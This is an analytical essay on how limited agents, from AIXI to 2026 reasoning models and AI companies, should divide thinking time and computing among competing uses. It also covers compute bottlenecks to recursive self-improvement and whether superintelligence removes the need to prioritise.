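Even a civilisation that captured all its star's light would have to use some of it to decide what to do with the rest. Classical decision theory leaves out the resources used in deciding. Its perfectly rational agent compares every option and chooses the one with the highest expected value, however long that takes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long to find it.

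### An agent that considers everything

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, takes this approach to its extreme. In each cycle it acts and then receives a perception, which includes a reward. To choose an action in cycle k, it looks ahead to the last cycle it cares about, m, and works out

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ.

Each max ranges over the agent's possible actions in one cycle, and each Σ sums over everything it might perceive next. The rewards are r_k to r_m. ξ is the probability of a given series of perceptions, averaged over every computable environment with more weight on simple ones. AIXI takes the action that achieves the first max.

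If AIXI has ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions per cycle, it must compare 10^40 futures to look 20 cycles ahead. To calculate the probability ξ of even one of them, it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without giving an answer.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, an environment could run the same program to predict AIXI's next action. Suppose this environment gives no reward as long as AIXI does what the program predicts, and full reward forever once AIXI does anything else. As the zero rewards accumulate, AIXI expects less and less reward from continuing as before. But the hypothesis that a different action would be rewarded fits all the data, so it never loses weight, and eventually a different action has the higher expected reward. AIXI then takes an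 action the program didn't predict, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's choices.

Under AIXI's standard definition, no program can converge on its exact choices, however long it runs. One reason is that no finite calculation can always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. A program can converge on the choices of an agent that does almost as well as AIXI, but nobody can tell how long it must run to get close.

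Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

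AIXItl takes about t · 2^l steps to make one decision, where l is the maximum length of a program in bits and t is the maximum number of steps each program can run. If l is 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 10^30 programs to run. A one-gigawatt data center with 2026 chips would need four years to make one decision, even if every program finished in one step. For programs of a thousand characters, there are more than 10^2,400. Before its first decision, AIXItl must also search through all possible proofs up to some length, which typically takes far longer.

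Hutter writes that the theory reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions". That is an achievement for a definition of intelligence, but it leaves out most of what makes intelligence difficult in practice, which is doing well without trying every possibility. Genewein and colleagues note that methods for approximating AIXI improve with more computing, but that brute-force methods need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily.

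### Better standards for a limited agent

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a more modest standard in 1955, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing.

Suppose Maria is looking for a flat. She scores each one from 0 to 100 by taste, and every score is equally likely. Each viewing takes effort worth 2 points to her, and she can still take any flat she has seen. The table compares some rules she could follow.

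| Maria's rule | Average viewings | Average score of her flat | Score minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 100 flats and take the best | 100 | 99 | −101 |
| View six and take the best | 6 | 86 | 74 |
| Take the first that scores 60 or more | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| Take the first that scores 80 or more | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Take the first that scores 95 or more | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Satisficing works very well here if she sets the level at 80 and badly if she sets it at 95. Simon's idea describes the behaviour of many people and organisations, but it isn't enough by itself to determine where they should set the level.

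In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from a second type, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Under this rule, Maria should view six flats if she has to fix the number in advance, since a seventh would add less than 2 points on average.

She can do better by deciding as she goes. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of thinking as an action with a value of its own:

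value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − value of the best action now − cost of the time it takes.

A computation is worth doing only if its net value is positive, which requires some chance that it will change what the agent does. If the best flat so far scores b, another viewing gains Maria (100 − b)²/200 points on average. This gain falls to 2 points when b reaches 80, so she should stop there. But looking only one step ahead can be a mistake, because the agent never starts if no single step could change its decision, even when three together might.

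Good's rule has a more serious problem. As Russell and Subramanian point out, working out the best way to think about a decision is often harder than making the decision. They therefore apply the test to whole programs. On a machine M, a program l is bounded-optimal for a set of environments E if it achieves the highest possible

V(l, M, E),

which is the average result of running l on M in those environments, including the effects of any delay. This standard never asks for the impossible, because some program must do at least as well as all the others. An eight-megabyte computer can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Finding it is another matter.

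The best program depends on the machine. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can read an address by one of three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If each letter arrives exactly six seconds after the last, the machine should use the five-second method. A machine twice as fast should use the seven-second method, which it can finish in 3.5 seconds. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, the original machine earns more on average by running the two-second method and then the five-second one (0.25) than by running only the seven-second one (0.21). In Russell and Subramanian's simulations of a mail sorter, a well-chosen sequence of methods beat the best single method by about 7 per cent on the same hardware.

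Psychologists use similar reasoning to explain human behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher works out which mental strategy would make the best use of a person's limited time and memory, then checks whether people use it. For example, people who adjust an estimate from a first guess usually stop too close to the guess. Stopping there may still be sensible if each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before. The approach needs independent evidence of how much time, memory and effort each strategy takes, because a researcher who is free to choose these amounts can make almost any behaviour look rational.

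### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, charge an agent for moving away from what it would do without thinking. Let p₀(x) be the probability that it would choose option x by habit, and U(x) the value of that option. The agent picks new probabilities p(x) to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

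The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second measures how much information the agent processed to get from p₀ to p, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of information. The solution makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). If β is very large, the penalty is close to zero and the agent almost always picks the best option. If β is zero, the agent does no thinking and follows its habit, p₀.

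With two options worth 1 and 0, no initial preference between them, and β = 1, a blind guess is worth 0.5 on average. Getting enough information to be certain which is better subtracts 0.69 from the payoff, leaving only 0.31. The best compromise is to pick the better option 73 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.62 after the deduction for information. So an agent whose payoff is reduced by the information it uses should accept some chance of choosing wrongly.

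In this two-option case, the information term has the same formula as the minimum heat, in units of kT, released by erasing a bit imperfectly. Ortega and Braun begin with a molecule in a box, where setting its position takes at least the energy that Landauer's principle requires, and suggest that other devices follow the same rule but need more energy. The information term doesn't measure how hard the problem is to compute. Finding the one schedule in 2^100 that works counts as 100 bits, whether the agent finds it in a thousand steps or has to try them all. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with computing time to future work.

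### How long to think

In all the theories that count the cost of thinking, an agent should stop when more thought would add less than it costs. Suppose the value of an answer after t seconds of thought is

100(1 − e^(−t/10)),

and each second costs 2, perhaps because a customer is waiting. The first second adds about 9.5 points, and each later second adds about 10 per cent less than the one before. At time t the answer is improving at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) points per second. This equals 2 when t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds. By then the answer is worth 80 and the wait has cost 32, which leaves 48.

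A mind s times faster should stop after (10/s) ln(5s) seconds. The table counts its thinking in seconds at the original speed.

| Speed | Best stopping time | Amount of thinking | Value of the answer | Cost of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 seconds | 16 seconds | 80 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.9 seconds | 39 seconds | 98 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 seconds | 85 seconds | 99.98 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 0.00015 seconds | 154 seconds | 99.99998 | 0.0003 |

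At a thousand times the speed, the mind does about five times as much thinking and still finishes almost 200 times sooner. It stops because more thinking would barely improve the answer. Greater speed therefore increases the amount of thinking worth doing but doesn't make it unlimited. A mind five times slower than the original shouldn't think at all, because even its first moments of thought would lose as much as they gained.

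Thinking time is still finite for the fastest mind in the table, but it is hardly scarce, since the shortage lowers that mind's score by only 0.0003 points out of 100. For someone who wants a good answer to this one question, that loss is too small for thinking time to count as a limit.

This assumes that each second still takes 2 points off the score. That holds if the only loss is to a waiting customer, who loses no more per second when the mind gets faster. But a faster mind can do more with each second, so if it has other worthwhile questions, each second becomes more valuable. Suppose the deduction per second rises a thousandfold along with the speed. The mind then stops after 0.016 seconds, having done as much thinking as the slow one, and gets the same 48 points. Likewise, a mind with 360 such questions and one hour can spend ten seconds on each and score 63 on each. A mind a thousand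 times faster would also score 63 on each if it had 360,000 questions to answer in that hour.

The example also depends on answers getting close to perfect quickly, which doesn't happen on a hard search problem if the mind has to try every possibility. So the time spent thinking can matter very little to a very fast mind, but only when the question is easy for it and it has little else to think about.

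### Deciding how long to decide

To find the best stopping point, the mind in the example had to know the curve and do some calculus, which also takes time. It could first decide how long to spend on that, but this decision would take time too, and so would deciding how long to spend on the decision. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of research on bounded rationality. Ortega and Braun describe the same paradox, in which an agent that tried to take all its limits into account would face a harder problem than one that had no limits.

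One reply is that the agent doesn't have to solve the problem. Evolution, training or a designer can give it a simple rule in advance, and the computation used to find that rule is then shared across every decision the agent makes. This is why Russell and Subramanian judge programs rather than individual decisions. Their approach leaves some of the difficulty to the designer, who also has limited time but can work slowly before the agent faces a deadline.

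Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent doesn't need to reason about its limits. It can keep drawing options at random, remembering the best one so far, until its resources run out. An outside observer could describe the result as a good trade-off between the option's value and the resources used to find it, although the agent never calculated that trade-off.

In a 1991 paper, the economist Barton Lipman argued that, under suitable conditions, the infinite regress of decisions about how to decide can be treated as one choice. This shows that the idea of optimal thinking is coherent, but it gives a real agent little help in finding the best choice.

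A crude rule can come close to the best one. An agent that doesn't know how much time it has can run the best one-second method, then the best two-second method, then four, eight and so on, and give its best answer so far when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian prove that this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline, provided the agent's machine is four times as fast. A mind a thousand times faster than the one in the example would lose less than half a point if its speed were cut to a quarter. The agent still needs a signal to stop, such as the deadline or an answer that reaches a preset level.

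Choosing exactly when to stop thinking also rarely helps much. The slow mind in the example loses less than two points out of 48 if it stops anywhere between 12 and 20 seconds. Within that range, spending another second to find the exact optimum would lose 2 points, which is more than it could gain. The regress rules out perfect control over one's own thinking, but given these replies, it is a weak argument against good control.

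### How AI models choose how long to reason

Language models now face this choice all the time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes time and computation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking" that February, which lets the model decide how much to reason instead of using a fixed budget. Anthropic's documentation, *Steering thinking*, explains that Claude may answer a simple question with no reasoning. Users can choose one of five effort levels as guidance, but the firm limit is a cap on the total length of the output.

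Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in March 2026 the company lowered the default effort in its programming tool from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort made most tasks much faster and the results only slightly worse. But users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Medium is nevertheless the default for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The best setting depends on the model as well as on how much its users mind waiting.

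Training can greatly reduce unnecessary reasoning. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. Its average response fell by 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the reduction was 76 per cent without further training for that test. *When2Think* (2026) reports that one widely used reasoning model wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest problems in a mathematics test. On the hardest problems, the paper's trained system used 2,276 fewer tokens than that model, with no loss of accuracy. Some rival methods saved tokens by cutting off reasoning that hard problems needed.

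More thinking helps most on moderately difficult questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of the reasoning made little difference on easy questions, which models nearly always got right, or on the hardest, which they nearly always got wrong. On questions that a model could sometimes solve, accuracy was highest near the typical length of its correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. This fits the theory of the value of computation, in which thinking is most valuable when it could change the answer. Similarly, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear link between length and accuracy on tests that mainly required reading an image correctly, where a model that has misread the image gains little by reasoning for longer.

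Models can also reach a correct answer and then lose it by continuing to think. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared real reasoning with an ideal version that stops at the first correct answer. The ideal version did better, even when the real one had more compute. No working system could match the ideal version, because the system would need to know the correct answer in advance, but the gap shows that extra thinking sometimes does harm.

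People seem better than reasoning models at giving up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) analysed thousands of attempts at visual puzzles. Among people who tried the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than failed ones. For the reasoning models, failed attempts were longer and contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually". This suggests that people often abandon an attempt that is going badly, though some of their failures were long too. The evidence about models is less direct because each model tried each puzzle only once, and the results on a test of relational reasoning were more mixed. A model's long failures aren't necessarily irrational, since training that rewarded right answers and ignored length would have penalised a long failure no more than a short one.

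Models do worst when several questions share one reasoning budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, mostly in mathematics. The models could see how many points each question was worth and answer in any order, but one limit on reasoning tokens covered the whole exam. A good student would start with the questions that offer many points for little work.

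The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The correlation between the order on the page and the order of work was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between a question's points and the effort it received was only between 0 and 0.11. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in five-question exams, but on only 40 per cent in 20-question exams. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even with a large budget for each question.

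The order of the questions could therefore lower a model's score substantially. When the easy questions were worth the most points but the hard ones came first, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy ones came first. Telling models to plan made them spread their effort over more questions, but they still almost entirely ignored how many points each question was worth.

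Fan and colleagues did not test the leading closed models of late 2026, which may do better. On exams with 20 questions, simply dividing the tokens equally among the questions would have helped the seven models they did test. Every one scored lower on the full exam than when it was given each question separately with an equal share of the tokens, by 5 points on average. Part of that gap may come from the distraction of seeing 20 questions at once. With only five questions, the models scored slightly higher when they divided the tokens themselves.

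## Dividing scarce resources among competing uses

The language models that Fan and colleagues tested had to divide one budget of reasoning among up to 20 exam questions, which is a small case of a general problem. An agent has a fixed stock R of some resource and n uses for it. If use i receives an amount x_i, it produces a value v_i(x_i). The agent has to choose the amounts that make

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_n(x_n)

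as large as possible, while x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n is no more than R.

Small swaps between uses show how best to divide a scarce resource. Suppose an AI company divides its computing time between experiments and customers, and each extra hour in either use adds a little less value than the hour before. If the last hour spent on experiments adds 5 units of value and the last hour spent on customers adds 3, moving one hour from customers to experiments gains about 2. With each further hour moved, experiments gain less and customers lose more. Moving hours no longer increases the total value once the last hour adds the same amount in both uses, perhaps 4 units.

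That common value, written λ, is the shadow price of the resource, or how much more value the company could get from one extra hour. Every use that receives anything satisfies v_i′(x_i) = λ, where v_i′ is the value of a little more of the resource in that use. If even the first hour of a third project would be worth only 3, which is less than λ, the project gets nothing. At the best division, λ is also the opportunity cost of an hour.

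A battery can store electricity for use tomorrow, so apart from storage losses, electricity should have the same shadow price on both days. Unused computing time is lost, so its shadow price may be high at noon and close to zero at night.

The rule doesn't work for all-or-nothing projects. A bridge that reaches halfway across a river is worthless, so its builder has to compare whole plans instead of small swaps. Choosing the best set of such projects for a fixed budget is NP-hard in general, although programs usually handle practical cases well.

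### When more is enough

How the shadow price falls as the stock grows depends on what the agent wants. For example, an agent might divide a stock R among three uses whose values are 5 ln x₁, 3 ln x₂ and 2 ln x₃, where each x is the amount that use receives. A little more of the resource is worth 5/x₁ in the first use, 3/x₂ in the second and 2/x₃ in the third. The agent does best when these are equal, which gives the uses 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the stock and a shadow price of 10/R. Multiplying the stock by ten leaves the shares unchanged and cuts the price to a tenth, so the price keeps falling as the stock grows but never reaches zero.

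Now suppose the agent can satisfy its wants completely. The first unit in each use is worth 10, and the value of further units falls linearly to zero at 50 units in the first use, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. With a stock of R units, the shadow price is 10(1 − R/100) until R reaches 100, and zero from there on.

| Stock | Shadow price, logarithmic values | Shadow price, wants that can be filled |
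|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0 |

With a stock of 1,000 units, the second agent can give every use all it could benefit from and still have 900 left, so it has no priorities to set. This is true only because each use reaches a point where more doesn't help. If the agent had another use that could always benefit from more, an extra unit would still have some value, though perhaps too little to matter.

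A bad division can do harm even when the shadow price is low. If the first agent splits its stock equally among the three uses instead of giving them 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it loses 0.69 units of value, as much as it would lose by throwing away about 7 per cent of the stock. The loss is the same whether the agent has 100 units or 100 billion, so even though each unit matters less as it gets richer, the proportions remain just as important. The next section covers whether human wants are more like the first case or the second.

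### Skill can make a resource scarcer

One might expect a more skilful agent to need less of everything. But each unit can also become more valuable, as each second did for the fast mind with many questions to answer. An agent that gets s times as much out of each unit has a shadow price of

λ = s · v′(sR),

where v′ is the value of a little more of what the resource achieves. Skill multiplies the price by s, and it also lowers v′, because the agent is closer to having all it wants.

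If the agent with fillable wants has 20 units, the shadow price is 8 at its original skill. The price rises to 12 if the agent becomes twice as skilful, returns to 8 at four times the skill, and falls to zero at five times, when 20 units achieve what 100 would have at the original skill and fill all its wants. If value is logarithmic in what the agent achieves, the price doesn't change with skill, because each unit achieves more but further achievement is worth proportionally less. If value grows with the square root of what the agent achieves, four times the skill doubles the price, and the price keeps rising with skill.

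AI companies may now be on the rising part of that curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was probably small at first, which made a large multiple easier to reach. Still, as the models became better programmers, the company found it worth taking computing from other research to run them.

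### When one input can't replace another

So far there has been only one resource. Most projects need several, and an abundance of one may or may not make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If two inputs K and L count equally, a standard formula for the output is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

or √(KL) when σ is exactly 1. When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. When it is above 1 they are substitutes, like gas and electric heating.

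With one researcher and one laboratory, the formula gives an output of 1 whatever the elasticity. The table shows what happens with a million researchers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with one laboratory | Output with two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 250,500 | 250,708 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a million researchers sharing a single laboratory achieve only twice as much as one researcher, and adding more researchers could not raise their output beyond that. (The formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work speeds up.) At an elasticity of 2, giving the million researchers a second laboratory increases their output by only a tiny percentage.

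In absolute terms, however, the extra researchers make the second laboratory more valuable in all three rows. It would add less than half a unit of output with one researcher, but 2, 414 or 207 units with a million, depending on the row. If superintelligence makes thought plentiful, the resources used alongside it become more valuable, as long as the agent still wants more output.

### Does AI research need more computing or more thought?

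Much of the debate about how fast AI could improve itself depends on this number. AI research needs both thinking, which AI may soon supply in enormous amounts, and computing hardware for experiments, which takes longer to build. As with drug trials, better thinking might replace some of the experiments but not all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question into an equation. If A is the quality of the algorithms, it improves at a rate of

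θ · A^φ · F^λ.

F is the formula above, applied to research computing and thought, though the two inputs need not count equally. θ is a constant, and λ here is a penalty for having many researchers work at once, not a shadow price, and is at most 1. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get easier if the exponent φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further.

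This loop can produce explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips if σ and φ + λ are both above 1. If σ is below 1, F can't rise past a ceiling, as in the first row of the table, so growth explodes only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off explosive growth without AI.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, is based on 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. In the first model, research computing per employee rose by 2.58 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, so σ was 2.58.

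The second model uses the number of experiments instead of the amount of computing. As leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing, and the price of a test near the largest scale rose faster than wages even though each operation got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

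So the same data support opposite conclusions. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the first model's estimate, which should not have happened if that model were right. But the second model relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, three parts for training to one for research, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run had never changed.

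Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that looks very different, in which 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of models. The two sources may define research and training differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were constant, since the method depends on changes over time, but a ratio that drifted could make both estimates unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

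### From one laboratory to a whole economy

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which production needs many tasks and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks are complements, the automated ones become cheap, spending moves to the tasks that are still hard to improve, and those tasks limit overall growth. Growth can then stay steady even as machines take over nearly every task. But if machines can also do the research that produces new ideas, growth may speed up, and under some conditions the model's output becomes infinite in a finite time. A real economy would run short of energy and materials before that happened.

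Later models add more ways for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI speeds up research, research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the loop returns more than went in, which they write as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1.

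They put the first number at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, so a one-point rise on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the actual increase per point at 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the effect has been growing, and the estimate relies on AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

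The paper also covers a slower loop, in which AI earns money that buys more chips. The limit on computing may not be permanent, because an agent that runs short of a complement has a strong reason to make more of it.

### Comparative advantage and cheap copies

An agent that does everything better than everyone else may still gain by leaving some jobs to others. David Ricardo explained why in 1817. Suppose an AI can either prove 20 small theorems or check 40 proofs in an hour, and a mathematician can prove one or check ten. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a theorem for each proof it checks, while the mathematician gives up only a tenth of one. If the AI moves one hour from checking to proving, and the mathematician moves four hours from proving to checking, together they check as many proofs as before and prove 16 more theorems.

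The argument depends on the AI having limited hours. If the AI could copy itself without using any resources, one copy could check proofs while another proved theorems, so checking would not reduce the number of theorems it proved.

Copies do need computing, though. If computing costs $1 an hour, an AI checks proofs for 2.5 cents each, so a mathematician who checks ten an hour can charge at most 25 cents an hour. Checking is still the mathematician's best job, since proving one theorem an hour would bring in at most 5 cents. Comparative advantage identifies the best job but doesn't guarantee a living wage. If computing were scarce enough to cost $100 an hour, the mathematician could earn up to $25 an hour.

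The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that limits on computing could keep people in well-paid work for this reason, even if AI did every job better. The argument holds while the shadow price of computing stays high, and every new data centre weakens it. Horses are a discouraging precedent. They presumably kept a comparative advantage over tractors and lorries at some tasks, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because most of them were no longer worth the cost of keeping. Unlike horses, people can own the machines, and customers sometimes pay extra for work done by a human.

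By the same reasoning, a superintelligence should sometimes use weaker programs. If running its largest model takes a thousand times as much computing as running a small one, and the small one can sort mail almost as well, it should use the small model to sort the mail.

### How AI companies divide their computing

AI companies have to divide their computing among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. By the split that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about $500 million of that $5 billion went to final training runs and $4.5 billion to experiments and other development work. They report similar proportions for Chinese companies.

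If OpenAI divided its money well, the last dollar it spent on experiments bought as much progress as the last dollar it spent on final training, so its spending does not show that experiments matter nine times as much. The shares show how strongly progress responds to each input. Under standard assumptions, a company that spends a third of its research budget on staff should expect 1 per cent more staff to add about a third of 1 per cent to its research output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company divides its budget badly, the shares reflect only what it believes about those effects.

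Serving customers is harder to compare with research, because it brings in revenue now, while a better model brings in revenue later. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors rather than sales. Such a company can give more of its chips to research than its revenue alone would support, as long as its investors agree.

### One famous problem or four thousand others

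In September 2026 OpenAI concentrated its resources on a few of the hardest problems in mathematics, and in October it published the results of using the same resources to try thousands of problems.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and since 2000 the question has carried a $1 million prize as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such a flow can break down. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents.

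OpenAI chose its target partly because of rumours. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, it heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set agents to work on all those still open and a few other important questions. The Navier–Stokes proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

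Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI accepted that it had heard about their work before it sent its first prompt. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had used drafts that the pair had put into the company's coding tool, and says the company replied that the model did not look up user data. Whoever deserves the credit, the rumour itself was useful, because news that someone has just solved a problem makes the next hour spent on it more likely to succeed and therefore more valuable.

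The October release came from a much broader search. OpenAI attempted about 4,000 research problems, by its own count, reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems with results, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of these results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the company sells to the public. OpenAI could have used that computing to answer subscribers' questions instead.

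Leech and colleagues convert the three hours, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result. This fits OpenAI's estimate, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that finding ten solutions in August took about $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 each. But the three-hour October average covers only the problems that produced results. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole search used 12,000 hours, which is about 32 hours and $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

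On that assumption, the search also gives a rough value for an hour of work. While such a broad search is still available, another hour on a hard problem is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in 32 chance of producing a result as good as the average one in the release, or a smaller chance of something much better.

The Navier–Stokes run used ten thousand agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, more than 70 times the hours spent on the whole October search. The comparison is loose, because an agent-hour may use much more or less computing than an hour of ChatGPT Pro, and the agents may not all have run throughout or worked on this one problem. OpenAI also could not have spent 880,000 hours on new problems as promising as the 4,000 it tried. Leech and colleagues mention a 45 per cent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, against 9 per cent in October. The rate would be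 expected to fall if OpenAI had tried the most promising problems first, though the two sets of problems may have differed in other ways.

The results also vary widely in value. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the 372 as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. One of these was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. If so, a company that stopped work on every problem after three hours would have missed it.

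However, extra computing doesn't always produce results. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Aaronson said on a podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were both using their strongest internal models to attack P versus NP, so far without success. Each further hour on that problem might bring a proof closer or achieve nothing, and the companies have to decide how many more to devote to it without knowing which.

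## Does superintelligence remove the need to prioritise?

Some people expect superintelligence to spare us choices like the one OpenAI and Anthropic face over P versus NP. Their reasons differ and need separate answers.

Some people claim that there will be enough for everything. In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom suggested that if the benefits were vast enough, how to divide them might matter less, since "even a tiny share" would guarantee a very long and very good life. Musk has gone further. In November 2025 he still allowed for "constraints like electricity and mass" (Business Today, *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash*, 2025). In January he predicted that everyone would have a "you can have whatever you want" income (Fortune, 2026). By June he was saying that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans" (Rogelberg, *Despite his new trillionaire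 status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, 2026).

The speed claim is that superintelligence will deliver everything so soon that the order makes no difference. Bostrom thought it likely that the first superintelligence would "speedily" develop every technology we can now foresee, including cures for ageing and disease. Musk expects that within five years AI will provide better medical care than anyone can get today.

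The delegation claim is that a superintelligence will do the choosing. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that "we could delegate many investigations and decisions to the superintelligence". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes and then criticises a recent version of the claim. In that version, people need only make sure that superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals it should, and can leave their other problems to it.

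| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Abundance | Goals are held back by a lack of intelligence, supply will outgrow all wants, and goals do not conflict |
| Speed | Goals are held back by a lack of intelligence, and any remaining delay costs nothing |
| Delegation | What to value is already settled |

### Is intelligence what every goal lacks?

Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, yet measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year. Most of these deaths could be prevented without new ideas, but that would take more money, nurses, refrigerated transport, peace and, in some places, trust.

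A superintelligence could help with all of these: it could design a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, plan better routes for the nurses, or find out why parents refuse. As Bostrom said, it is hard to name a goal that more intelligence wouldn't help with. But each goal may also need things other than intelligence. Even when thought is plentiful, experiments and construction take time, and nurses still have to reach the village.

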